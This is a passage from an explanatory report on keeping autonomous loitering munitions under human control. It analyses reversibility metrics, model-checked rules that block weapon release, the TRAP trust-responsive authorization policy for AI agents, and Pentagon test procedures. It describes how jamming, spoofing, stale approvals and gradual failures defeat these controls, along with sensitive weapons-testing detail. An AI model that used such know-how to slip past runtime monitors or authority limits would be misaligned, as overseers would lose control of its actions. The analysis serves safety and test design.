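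The medical comparison has limits. A doctor reading a patient's directive can notice circumstances the patient never imagined and ask what the patient would have wanted, but software applies the conditions as written. A control directive also endangers people who never agreed to it, while a care directive mainly endangers the person who signed it.

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that relying on limits set in advance does not amount to losing control. He considers some demands for live supervision to be disguised bans on autonomous weapons. His example is an office thermostat that he can set only early in the morning. If a colleague with a medical condition visits later and the room is too cold, he still had control of the thermostat and is at fault for not thinking of the visitor. The argument works for responsibility, since the person who chose the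 settings is answerable for the foreseeable results. But assigning responsibility does not prevent the harm to the colleague, and it does not establish whether an attack can still be stopped.

The two designs could share most of their settings. Both would let the munition fly, search and track under jamming, and Oktenli's exception for certain targets is close to a short advance directive. They differ on how to treat unlisted targets and on who has to write the list. A directive also needs its own rules for when the munition loses and regains permission to attack. If the munition cannot tell whether it is inside the search area because of spoofing, the directive's area condition has failed, even though the directive never required a link. The munition should then stop attacking, and a single good position reading should not be enough for it to resume.

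## What proofs and simulations show about permission rules

The rules for withdrawing and restoring a weapon's permissions are short, so engineers can write them down exactly and check them before building hardware. A program can search every situation that a small model of the rules allows, or run the rules through many simulated failures. These checks find faults that people easily overlook, such as an approval that stays valid after the link fails. Most of the published work concerns robots and software agents, so applying it to weapons requires some care.

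### Two mathematical definitions of reversibility

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Researchers in this field have defined reversibility precisely. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, call an action reversible if some later sequence of actions leads back to the state before it. For an action *a* in a state *s*, they define the degree of reversibility within *K* steps:

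φ_K(*s*, *a*) = the highest probability, over every way of acting afterwards, of returning to *s* within *K* steps

With no limit on the number of steps, an action with a degree of 1 is reversible and one with a degree of 0 is irreversible. When chance affects the outcome, many actions fall in between.

In the earlier example, suppose the munition has just started its dive, each step is one second, and *K* is 60. If a pull-up succeeds 98 times in 100, the degree is 0.98, because the best action is to pull up at once. Grinsztajn and colleagues also define a version for a system that follows a fixed policy, and this version fits a weapon better. If the munition pulls up only on command, and the operator's command arrives 95 times in 100, the degree under this version is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. If the link has failed and the lost-link setting is to continue, the degree is 0, even though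 the munition could still physically pull up.

If "reversible" means returning to exactly the same state, all these figures are 0, because the munition has used battery charge that it can't get back. Somebody therefore has to decide which parts of the state must be restored for an action to count as reversible.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, instead define irreversible decisions as those with a "large expected cost of reversal", which may be physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Their examples include the use of kinetic force, and they would give AI no authority over any such decision.

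The table applies both definitions to the munition, ignoring battery charge in the second column.

| Action | Chance of return within 60 seconds | Cost of reversal | Do the definitions agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the camera | 1 | None | Yes, reversible |
| Fly for eight minutes to the search area | 0, but close to 1 within ten minutes | Battery charge | Only if *K* is long enough |
| Launch a munition that cannot land | 0 | The price of a munition | No: irreversible by return, cheap by cost |
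| Send the truck's position to an artillery unit | 1, if the state covers only the munition | Possibly lives | No: reversible by return, costly by cost |
| Start the dive | 0.93 with a working link | Little until 21:09, but Shu and Wei list kinetic force as irreversible | No: mostly reversible by return |
| Last three seconds of the dive | 0 | Nothing restores the dead | Yes, irreversible |

The cost definition handles the launch and the artillery message better, because it considers harm outside the munition. But no payment reverses a death, so the cost of a death is infinite, and an infinite cost multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Every flight over a town carries a tiny chance of a crash that kills someone, so every such flight would count as irreversible. To avoid this, the definition would have to give death a finite cost and specify how high a cost counts as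 "large", but it does neither.

Shu and Wei defend their strict limit with a calculation. If each of *N* actions independently has a probability *p* of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With one wrongful strike per 1,000 attacks, that chance reaches about 50 per cent after 700 attacks. The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to human operators who make mistakes at the same rate.

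Their limits are also too broad for most armed forces. The ban on irreversible decisions would rule out a ship's automatic missile defence, even when the crew has only 60 seconds to deal with eight missiles. Another limit bars AI from direct control of critical resources, including weapons systems, which taken literally would prevent software from even keeping a munition circling.

### Finding the point of no return in a simulator

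*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) avoids the battery problem by testing whether a robot can return to any acceptable starting state. By this standard, a munition that has broken off its dive and is circling again has recovered, even with less charge. The program saves the complete state of a simulation, tries ways of getting back, records whether any worked and then restores the saved state. It also records the recovery horizon, the smallest number of steps a recovery needs.

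A failed search for a way back does not prove that none exists, so this method can wrongly class states as irreversible. That error is on the safe side when software uses the result to decide whether to ask a person. It would be dangerous if software stopped trying to break off an attack once it classed the attack as irreversible.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) points out that every state after an irreversible state is also irreversible, and so every state before a reversible one is reversible. A simulator therefore only has to find the first irreversible state, which is the point of no return. If it saves the state of a 12-second dive every tenth of a second, it has 120 states to consider, and by halving the range each time it needs at most seven tests. This ordering applies to what is physically possible, but not to an operator's control, which can be lost when the link fails at 21:02 and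 regained when the link returns at 21:05.

Software can also estimate reversibility from experience, without a simulator that it can rewind. Grinsztajn and colleagues train a neural network to tell which of two observations came first, because events that always happen in the same order are probably hard to reverse. *Learning to Undo* (2025) uses a more direct method, which records each state and action, waits up to *K* steps to see whether the system returns to that state, and updates a running average. Both estimates depend on what the system has done before. If a munition completed every dive in training, its data would contain no examples of pulling up, so the estimate of reversibility at the start of a dive would be far too low.

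Shaik and Venkataraman describe another weakness of judging by the order of events. An object that has fallen to the floor looks the same from one moment to the next, as does one resting safely on a table, so a program that looks only for a direction in time cannot tell them apart.

Their experiments also show that mistakes can be made recoverable without becoming less frequent. A simulated robot arm learned to move objects around a table with nobody to put fallen objects back. As the researchers moved the goals closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent. When they added a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table just as often, but no run ended with one out of reach. A detonation cannot be undone, so a weapon's mistakes have to be made recoverable earlier, through an abort. Shaik and Venkataraman also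 tried a safety shield that intervened before a failure. It could predict the trap accurately, but recovery succeeded mainly where the robot could still avoid it. Similarly, a munition that detects its mistake at 21:10, one second after its point of no return, can no longer abort.

### How a model checker tests the blocking rule

Whether software can ever reach a forbidden state is a narrower question, and one that a computer can sometimes settle completely. The basic safety rule for a weapon is that in no reachable state is the system both degraded and able to release. "Release" here includes starting a munition's final dive. Engineers write the rule like this, where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not":

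□ ¬(degraded ∧ release enabled)

A very small model of the munition needs only three facts: whether the link works, whether the munition holds an approval, and whether the software has enabled release. Together they allow eight combinations. Four events change them:

- The operator approves the attack, which is possible only while the link works, and the munition stores the approval.
- The link fails, and the software blocks release.
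- The link returns.
- The munition finishes lining up, and the software enables release if it finds a stored approval.

A model checker is a program that tries every possible order of events, whereas a test run tries only one. It starts from the initial state and applies each event that could happen next. It records each new state, checks the rule there, and repeats the process from that state until no new ones appear. If a state breaks the rule, the checker prints the events that led to it.

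In this model, the checker finds a violation after three events. The times come from the earlier jamming example, in which the operator approves at 20:50 and the munition needs five seconds to line up.

| Time | Event | Link | Approval | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:49 | None yet | Working | None | Blocked |
| 20:50 | The operator approves | Working | Stored | Blocked |
| 20:52 | A jammer cuts the link | Failed | Stored | Blocked |
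| 20:55 | The munition finishes lining up | Failed | Stored | Enabled |

The software correctly blocked release when the link failed. Three seconds later, a different routine re-enabled release because it checked for an approval but not for a working link. A tester who always let the munition line up before cutting the link could miss this fault.

One repair is to check the link before enabling release. The model then has five reachable states, and the rule holds in all of them. But if the link returns at 20:56, the munition still holds the approval from 20:50 and can attack without a new one. This does not break the rule, because the link is working. The designer needs a second rule that allows release only if the operator has approved since the last link failure.

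Erasing the approval whenever the link fails satisfies both rules and leaves only four reachable states. Suppose, however, that messages travel through a relay aircraft that stores them until it can deliver them. If the link fails after the operator approves but before the message arrives, the relay delivers the old approval when the link returns, and the munition lines up and attacks, breaking the second rule again. The earlier proof was correct for its model, which had no relay. With a relay, each approval needs a time stamp or serial number that the munition checks.

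In his August essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli says legal reviewers should examine such transitions before anyone uses the weapon. A model checker is well suited to this task, and a lawyer can read the list of events it prints without knowing how to program.

The method works only for small models. Every additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so 20 facts give about a million and 60 give about a billion billion. No checker can list every image a camera might produce. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, conclude that autonomous systems are too complex for traditional model-based techniques, and that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to assess a whole system. Their conclusion doesn't rule out proofs about small parts, such as a release block kept separate from the neural network.

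### Checking an approval again at the moment of action

Civilian software has the same problem with old approvals. In *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, Fernandez (2026) describes a program that receives permission to transfer money before the bank flags the recipient's account. If the program does not recheck its permission, it sends the money anyway. Fernandez calls this execution under stale authority. A theorem in the paper states that if a system's surroundings keep changing and it does not recompute its authority when it acts, it will eventually act without valid authority.

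The proof assumes that the facts behind the approval will at some point stop holding. A system that has not rechecked them will then act on an outdated approval. That inference is correct, but the proof does not establish that the relevant facts will change. A truck on an empty road, for example, can keep moving and still be a lawful target. The proof therefore shows that an unchecked approval can go wrong, which is weaker than the theorem's claim that it eventually will.

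Fernandez's remedy is to re-evaluate every required fact and allow three outcomes. The system executes the action if the facts support it, denies it if they rule it out, and halts if it cannot establish them. For example, a munition would deny the attack if its camera clearly showed a bus instead of the approved truck, and halt if smoke filled its view. After a halt, the system looks for the missing information and tries again.

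Automatic retrying suits a bank better than a weapon. Fernandez considers it an advantage that execution resumes once the missing facts become observable, but if the munition resumed immediately, a jammer could control when it attacks, as in the earlier example. A designer could prevent this by adding a new operator approval to the required facts.

An attack also takes time, so a single check at the start is not enough. A check at 21:00 is nine seconds old when the munition reaches its point of no return at 21:09. Software that checks ten times a second makes 90 checks in that time. If each check independently has a one in 1,000 chance of halting a valid attack by mistake, about 9 per cent of valid attacks will be halted. That error rate is reasonable near a clinic, but a ship's crew firing at an incoming missile might not accept it.

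### Oktenli's verification and simulation figures

In his abstract for DARPA, Oktenli reports his own model-checking and simulation results for his four-level design, which limits how much a rover may do. TLC, a model checker for the specification language TLA+, searched 48,751 states and verified eight safety properties. In 350 simulation runs across seven hostile scenarios, the design had an unsafe action rate of 3.4 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for a single on-off threshold and 18.7 per cent for Simplex switching.

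His other publications support them only in part. *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture*, published on 4 March 2026, lists formal proof as future work and relies on simulation and ten fixed test cases. The 48,751-state check must therefore have come later or covered a different version. His companion report from the same month, *Sensor Attestation and Trust Anchoring (SATA)*, describes a separate check of 18,892 states, which concerns the sensor trust score rather than the levels of authority. The public record of the *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* confirms the 350 runs and seven scenarios and mentions formal models among its files, but its description gives neither the number of states nor the three percentages. The code is public, so other researchers could try to repeat the work.

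The search covered 48,751 states, but that number does not show whether the eight properties were the right ones to check, and the abstract does not list them. TLC can search only a finite set of values, while the trust score can take any value between 0 and 1, so the model has to use rounded scores. The proof covers the rounded model, and the rover's code may behave differently at scores in between.

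The simulation figures depend on what counts as unsafe. For its proposed physical tests, the abstract defines an unsafe action as any command that exceeds the speed or turning limit for the rover's current level. If the simulations used the same definition, they measured how well the design obeyed its own driving limits, not how well it controlled the release of a weapon. They would have counted briefly speeding in an empty field as unsafe, but not driving into a person at a permitted speed.

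It is also unclear what the percentages measure. No whole number of runs out of 350 gives 18.7 per cent, since 65 runs would be 18.6 per cent and 66 would be 18.9. The figures are presumably either shares of individual commands or averages over the runs. If they are shares of commands, a few very bad runs could account for most of the unsafe commands.

Simplex, the stronger of the two alternatives, switches to a backup controller, as Auto GCAS does. *DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025) uses it to back up learning components. Simplex's results depend heavily on where engineers put the safety boundary that triggers the switch. Simplex also doesn't use the four levels, so a comparison based on their limits may favour the design that does.

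Oktenli proposes 75 runs on a physical rover to test how well the simulations predict reality. He would accept the result if the unsafe rate on the rover was at most three times the simulated rate. The simulated rate was 3.4 per cent, so a physical rate of 10.2 per cent would still pass. This standard is generous, although it helps that he set it before the tests.

### Sudden and gradual failures in the TRAP study

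Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) describe a similar rule in much more detail in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. Their Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP) withdraws authority quickly and restores it slowly. They tested it on artificial signals meant to represent an AI agent's condition, without using a weapon or a working agent. The policy's levels of authority are not tied to concrete permissions.

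At each step the policy computes a readiness score from three values between 0 and 1:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the score into six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. Three rules then apply in order:

- If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous step, authority drops at once to the level that the new score supports.
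- Otherwise, if readiness is at least 0.05 above the upper boundary of the current level, the policy counts that step. After three such steps in a row, authority rises by one level.
- In all other cases authority stays where it is.

With trust at 0.70, stability at 0.80 and risk at 0.25, readiness is 0.54, which supports authority level 3. If a failure changes trust to 0.40, stability to 0.60 and risk to 0.70, readiness falls to 0.24, which supports level 1. This fall of 0.30 in one step exceeds the 0.10 threshold, so authority drops from level 3 to level 1 immediately.

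Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with several other policies on the same 100 generated sequences. Each sequence had 100 steps, with a failure at step 40 and the start of recovery at step 60. The most useful comparison is with a symmetric rule, which needs three readings in a row to lower or raise authority. When the failure was abrupt, TRAP cut authority in the same step as the failure in all 100 sequences, and the symmetric rule took two steps longer. TRAP also began to restore authority sooner, after an average of 10.7 steps of recovery compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule, although the gain came from about a third of the sequences.

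The researchers then spread the same failure over 5, 10 or 20 steps. They counted how many of the 20 steps between failure and recovery each policy allowed more authority than readiness supported. The policy in the last column keeps authority at a fixed level.

| Length of the decline | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (abrupt) | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| 5 steps | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
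| 10 steps | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| 20 steps | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

Under gradual failures, TRAP did about as badly as no policy. It lowered authority in only four sequences, all with the five-step decline, because random variation produced one large drop in each. The numbers improve slightly for longer declines only because readiness takes longer to fall below the level the agent already holds.

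The first rule causes this because it responds to the speed of a decline, regardless of its depth. Suppose readiness again falls from 0.54 to 0.24, but by 0.05 a step.

| Step | Readiness | Level it supports | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
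| 6 | 0.24 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

No single step exceeds 0.10, so TRAP stays at level 3 indefinitely. The symmetric rule compares readiness directly with the boundaries, and in this example it always reaches the right level, but late.

A threshold low enough to catch the slow decline would constantly withdraw authority from a system that is working normally. A decline of 0.30 over 20 steps averages 0.015 a step, while a new risk reading alone can move the score by 0.03 during normal operation. Shihab and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.05 and 0.15, but only with abrupt failures, which were so large that all the settings worked equally well.

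They suggest keeping the rule for sudden drops and adding a fallback based on the level of readiness, but they have not tested it. In the example above, a fallback that acted at once would lower authority to level 2 at step 1 and to level 1 at step 4. The rover in Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* already works this way, since it loses a level whenever trust falls below 0.6, however slowly. One of his seven planned experiments lowers trust gradually, which would test this behavior.

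TRAP also restores authority on doubtful grounds. Of the increases it granted during recovery, 55.5 per cent came while trust was still below 0.60, a threshold the researchers chose, compared with 48.0 per cent for the symmetric rule. This can happen because TRAP's formula adds its values, so good stability and low risk can make up for poor trust. With trust at 0.40, perfect stability and no risk, readiness is 0.50, enough to support level 3. Oktenli's formula avoids this by multiplying its values, which is safer for a weapon.

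Two agents in the same condition can also hold different levels. Shihab and colleagues found that, at a readiness of 0.536, one agent could remain at level 0 and another at level 3, depending on how each had reached that readiness. Any rule with hysteresis depends partly on history in this way. An operator supervising ten munitions therefore cannot assume that identical sensor readings mean identical permissions, so the control station has to display each munition's permission state separately.

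### Failures that the software does not notice

In the TRAP study, the readiness score fell, and a better rule would have reacted to the drop. But skilful spoofing leaves every reading normal, so the score would not fall.

A model can represent undetected spoofing only if it treats the actual navigation fault and the software's warning as separate facts. A checker can then prove, for every order of events, that release stays blocked whenever the software has flagged a navigation fault. The proof fails if the requirement is instead that release stays blocked whenever navigation is actually false. In the failing sequence, the operator approves the attack, spoofing starts, no flag appears, and the munition lines up and attacks. Changing the permission rule cannot remove this sequence, because the rule depends only on the flag. The munition needs another source of evidence, such as a camera that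 recognises landmarks.

Fernandez accepts this limit, and his guarantee covers only what the system can observe. Oktenli's SATA report relies on a security chip that signs each sensor record, which makes it very hard for an attacker to replay an old record or alter one through the network. The report assumes the chip is intact, but even an intact chip will correctly sign a false position if the receiver took it from a counterfeit signal.

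Ordinary failures also take time to detect. Suppose the munition is due to receive one message a second and declares the link lost after four fail to arrive. Release can then stay enabled for up to four seconds after the link fails, so the real weapon breaks the rule that release is never enabled while the link is down. A checker that tracks time could prove only that the violation never lasts longer than four seconds. In the 12-second dive, the munition must begin to pull up by 21:09. If the link fails after 21:05, the software detects the failure too late to break off the attack.

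Declaring the link lost after a single missing message would shorten the delay to about one second. But if one message in 20 went missing by chance, about 37 per cent of dives would break off before 21:09 even though nobody was jamming. Requiring four missing messages in a row almost eliminates these false alarms. A model checker can show the consequences of either setting, but engineers have to measure the real delay and the real rate of lost messages on the weapon, with its own radio and under jamming.

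## How official tests check that a weapon stays blocked

Even when a proof shows that a permission rule has no gaps, the real weapon must be tested to find out how quickly its radio detects a jammer or whether a technician loaded the right software. The US armed forces run two main kinds of test. Engineers run developmental tests while they are still building a system, and separate military agencies run operational tests, in which ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's documents on both kinds call for testers to explore failures and degraded states, but each programme decides how many trials are enough and what to record.

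### What the Pentagon's test documents require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests measure how well a system survives attack and destroys targets. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers methods and advice for developmental tests and describes itself as "not a directive". Their key wording on four subjects follows.

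| Subject | Manual 5000.101 (binding) | 2025 guidebook (advice) |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded states | Link the live system to simulations to "explore failure states" and study performance "under degraded states safely" | Test "network failures or slow responses", and check recovery and "graceful degradation" |
| Electronic attack | "Cognitive electronic attack" appears once, as an example | Use simulated enemies to "probe weaknesses and identify failure points" |
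| Safety | Evaluate the minimising of "AI accidents, mistakes, or misuse" | Fit a monitor that can guide the system to "a fail-safe condition" |
| Retesting | As models are trained, "identify the required testing, regression, and validation processes" | Repeat failure tests to confirm that "failures are consistently handled after new code changes" |

Regression tests are old tests that engineers repeat after a change, to check that nothing that used to work has broken.

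In his August essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli reads the manual as directing testers to include cognitive electronic attack, jamming that adapts to its target. But the manual mentions it only in brackets, next to cyber survivability, so a planner could leave it out. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), is much firmer, requiring operational testers to represent a "contested, congested, and constrained" radio environment and the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous" courses of action where the threat is relevant.

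That volume mainly covers whether a system survives and still does its job. A munition that completes its attack despite heavy jamming would look like a success in such a test, even if its permission to attack should have lapsed when the jamming began. Testers need a separate check to find out whether it stays blocked.

The safety clause in Manual 5000.101 has a similar gap. Its examples of harm concern "users, equipment, or other systems", but not bystanders. Test plans must also satisfy Directive 3000.09 where it applies, which gives bystanders some protection because the directive is meant to prevent unintended engagements.

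The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced types of AI, because the Pentagon considers test procedures for them too immature. It would therefore not apply to a munition whose flight controller learned by trial and error. The rules that block release are usually ordinary code, which is much easier to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls AI that follows hand-written rules "just software", which standard methods can test. It describes comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible for many AI components", partly because small changes in input can change their output. Testers can therefore hope to learn more about whether a munition stays blocked than about whether it recognises a truck.

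### Whether testers must record the permission state

Oktenli argues that the Pentagon already requires most of the right tests, but that none of its procedures makes the permission state over time a standard measurement. He is right about Manual 5000.101. Testers must collect data on how the system senses, processes and acts, and must document unexpected outcomes, but the manual does not call for a log of what the software was allowed to do at each moment. The companion volume calls for test plans to give the "state or mode of operation" for each scenario, but this describes the planned scenario and need not show what happened during the test.

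The 2025 guidebook recommends what it calls cognitive instrumentation, in which engineers build tools into the system that log its sensor readings, its internal picture of the surroundings and its "decision-making pathways". Programmes are not obliged to follow the guidebook, but one that did could also log the permission state using little storage. Three yes-or-no permissions, recorded ten times a second for half an hour, take up less than 7 kilobytes.

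The log matters because a weapon can pass a test by luck. Suppose testers switch a jammer on and off for two minutes while the munition circles, and it never dives. It passes if they judge only the outcome. But the log might show that permission to dive came back three times, for nine seconds in all, and that the munition didn't dive only because the operator had not approved an attack. Oktenli wants testers to plot the permissions during the jamming and check whether they shrink at the declared point, whether they return too early, and whether old evidence survives a change of software version.

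Under Directive 3000.09, tests after a software change must identify any new operating states, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order further tests of each one. Changes to the "state transition matrix", which lists the system's states and what moves it between them, may require operational tests of the whole system. Testers also need the log for this work, because they cannot tell whether a weapon followed its matrix without a record of the states it passed through.

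### A test plan for the loitering munition

This worked plan uses the munition from the earlier example, again with invented figures. Testers use an inert version with the real computer, radio and fuze electronics, but with a dummy filling, and a current sensor in place of the detonator. They attach recorders to the arming line, the firing line and the data bus that carries the dive command. These recorders have to be independent because faulty software could log "blocked" while a line was live. For a bomb on a drone, testers would also monitor the release-consent wire and the circuit that opens the rack.

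The settings are the same as in the earlier design. Approvals still have a 15-second limit, and the link counts as lost after four missed messages, which are sent one second apart. Arming now requires the same conditions as starting a dive. As before, the munition must begin to pull up within the first nine seconds of a dive.

| Fault | Arm the warhead | Start the dive | Fire, once a dive has begun |
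|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | Works | Works | Works |
| Link cut suddenly | Blocked in 4 s | Blocked in 4 s | Pulls up if the cut comes in the first 5 s |
| Commands jammed, video still arriving | Blocked in 4 s | Blocked in 4 s | Pulls up if jamming starts in the first 5 s |
| Link fading over two minutes | Blocked after four misses in a row | Blocked after four misses in a row | Pulls up after four misses in a row, if time remains |
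| Link jammed for 5 s, clear for 8 s, repeatedly | Stays blocked in the clear spells | Stays blocked in the clear spells | Pulls up in the first jammed spell, if time remains |
| Satellite signal jammed suddenly | Blocked in 1 s | Blocked in 1 s | Dive may continue on the camera |
| False position drifting by 1 metre a second | Blocked when sources differ by 50 m | Blocked when sources differ by 50 m | Dive may continue on the camera |
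| Smoke thickening over 30 s | Blocked when the track breaks | Blocked when the track breaks | Pulls up when the track breaks, if time remains |
| Approval held for 16 s in a relay | Blocked | Blocked | Not reached |
| Main processor frozen | Blocked in 1 s | Blocked in 1 s | Separate monitor pulls up, if time remains |
| Old software version loaded | Blocked before launch | Blocked before launch | Not reached |
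| Link cut while a false position drifts | Blocked in 4 s | Blocked in 4 s | Pulls up if the cut comes in the first 5 s |
| Link and satellite signal jammed on and off together | Blocked until both are good for 10 s and the operator approves again | The same | Pulls up in the first jammed spell, if time remains |

The control row is there because a munition with a flat battery passes every blocking test. Arming and diving have the same expected results here, but they use different circuits, so a tester who watched only the flight path could miss a live arming line.

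Each trial has to meet three criteria:

- Blocking. From the deadline in the table until recovery, no current flows on the arming or firing line and no dive command appears on the bus. A brief pulse counts as a failure even if another barrier stops it.
- Fallback. The munition starts its fallback action within a second of the block, completes it and stays out of areas where it could endanger people.
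- Recovery. No permission returns before the link and position have been good for ten unbroken seconds and the operator has approved again. Once both conditions hold, permission does return.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests an addition to the recovery test. It recommends that robots in general resume a task only after the fault is resolved "and authority is renewed", with a limit on repeated automatic attempts. For the munition, the limit might be three failed recoveries, after which it flies home and stops asking the operator for a new approval.

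Gradual faults are the most likely to go undetected. If a fading link loses half its messages at random, four misses in a row during the nine seconds in which a dive can be aborted would occur in only about 22 per cent of dives. In the other 78 per cent, the munition would treat the link as working, although any single abort command had only an even chance of arriving. Shihab and colleagues found a related weakness in a rule that reacted only to sudden drops. Counting all misses among the last eight messages, consecutive or not, would detect the fault in more dives. The drifting position takes 50 seconds to reach its limit, and the log should record what the munition was allowed to do in that time.

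Combined faults can make the fallback fail even though the weapon stays blocked, and testers who check only the firing line would record a pass. For example, if the link fails while the munition's position estimate is drifting, the munition correctly does not dive and heads for its stored safe area. But it navigates by a false position, so it may end up circling over a village.

No row covers a good decoy, because the software would detect nothing wrong and would correctly leave every permission in place. Testers should still fly against decoys to see whether the operator notices. They should also keep some jamming patterns secret, because a developer who knows that the jammer runs for five seconds at a time can tune the software to that. Manual 5000.101 already requires testers to withhold a set of test data from the developers.

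### Simulation, bench and range tests

A simulation can run thousands of jammed missions overnight without endangering anyone. Manual 5000.101 requires test strategies to include modelling of "infrequent and dangerous conditions", such as a link that fails one second before the point of no return. However, a simulation's results depend on its assumptions. If the programmers assume that a jammer blocks the signal completely, the simulation will never include a case where the munition receives half a message.

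In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the munition's real computer, radio and fuze electronics sit on a bench while a simulator feeds them artificial signals. This exposes timing and wiring faults that a pure simulation leaves out, such as a processor that takes 300 milliseconds to restart and briefly energises the arming line while restarting. Testers can also send false satellite signals through a cable, which is much harder to do outdoors. Manual 5000.99 lists the danger GPS jamming poses to commercial airliners as a safety limit on tests.

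Range tests add real weather, vibration, terrain and crews. Hills reflect radio signals, antennas lose contact in steep turns, and tired operators misread their screens. Range tests are also slow and expensive, and the 2025 guidebook reports that current ranges lack the software tools to evaluate autonomous behaviour. Testers commonly compromise by flying a real munition over a range and feeding it simulated targets and threats, so they do not need forty real vehicles on the ground.

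The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends using a runtime-assurance monitor during tests. The monitor helps keep the range safe, but it can also interfere with the measurement. If it intervenes before the munition's own block can act, the trial shows only that the monitor works. If troops will receive the weapon without the monitor, that trial doesn't show whether their weapon will stay blocked. Testers therefore need to record which acted first and count a trial as a pass only if the munition's own block did.

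### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the munition fails to block with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a run that long without a failure would happen less than about once in 20 attempts. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so testers who see one need about 474 trials in all to make the same claim.

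Fuze designers must meet a pre-launch failure rate of one in a million. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to support that figure. At five minutes per trial, one test bench would have to run continuously for more than 28 years.

The plan above has 12 faults and three commands, which make 36 combinations. Running 300 trials of each would take 10,800 trials and 900 hours on one bench, or about 38 days without a break. This is feasible on a bench, but not with test flights. If a programme could run only 300 trials in total, each combination would get about eight, and eight clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent. Pooling all 300 clean trials would put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the average failure rate, but the average could be that low even if the munition failed almost a third of the time in one combination.

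The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running identical software 300 times on identical inputs is in effect one trial, so testers have to vary the timing, speed, temperature and signal strength. The 2025 guidebook describes search programs that look for the conditions in which a system's behaviour changes abruptly. These find faults much faster than random trials, but 3/*n* no longer applies to the results because the test conditions are not random. An enemy doesn't choose conditions at random either, so a failure rate of 1 per cent across all jamming patterns gives little assurance if the failures all come from one pattern that the enemy can repeat.

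A software update weakens the evidence further, because the old trials tested a different program. Repeating all 10,800 trials after every update would be slow, and armies at war may update a drone's software every few weeks. The guidebook suggests isolating critical code from the rest. If engineers can show that a new target-recognition model cannot affect the release block, a smaller set of regression tests may be enough to check the block. Manual 5000.101 also calls for testers to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode when it performs badly. That return needs its own tests, because an approval given under the new version should not remain valid afterward.

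### Combining trials with injected faults, proofs and interlocks

Testers can get much further by causing the rare event themselves. In fault injection, they cut the link or freeze the processor in every trial and measure how often the munition fails to block. The overall rate is then:

chance of the fault × chance of failing to block when it happens

If the link fails by accident on one flight in 100, and 300 trials support a 1 per cent limit on failures to block, then both failures would occur together on at most one flight in 10,000. Adding a separate mechanical lock that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed would reduce that limit to one in ten million, provided that nothing disables both barriers at once. The earlier calculation on shared causes shows how much the result depends on that condition.

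This reasoning works for accidents, but if an enemy jams every flight, the chance of the fault is 1, and the combined rate with the mechanical lock rises to one in 100,000, a hundred times higher. A programme that quotes a failure rate for its weapon should say whether it assumed someone was trying to cause the failure.

Testing the barriers separately also takes fewer trials. Supporting a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so two barriers need about 6,000. Testing directly for a rate of one in a million would take about three million. This reduction assumes that the barriers fail independently. Engineers can partly test that assumption through fault injection, by heating the whole munition, flooding the compartment or cutting the main power and checking whether both barriers fail together.

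A proof covers unlikely sequences of events, which trials handle worst. The model checker described earlier found that the munition could line up and attack after its link had failed, a sequence that thousands of random trials might miss. But it could not measure how long a real processor takes to restart. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems accordingly treats formal methods as a complement to physical tests.

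The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends gathering all this in an assurance case, a written argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. It also proposes certifying systems task by task, as instructors do with human trainees. A programme could then certify the munition to search and track under jamming while withholding certification to attack, which may need years of further evidence.

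### Golden Horde and later range trials

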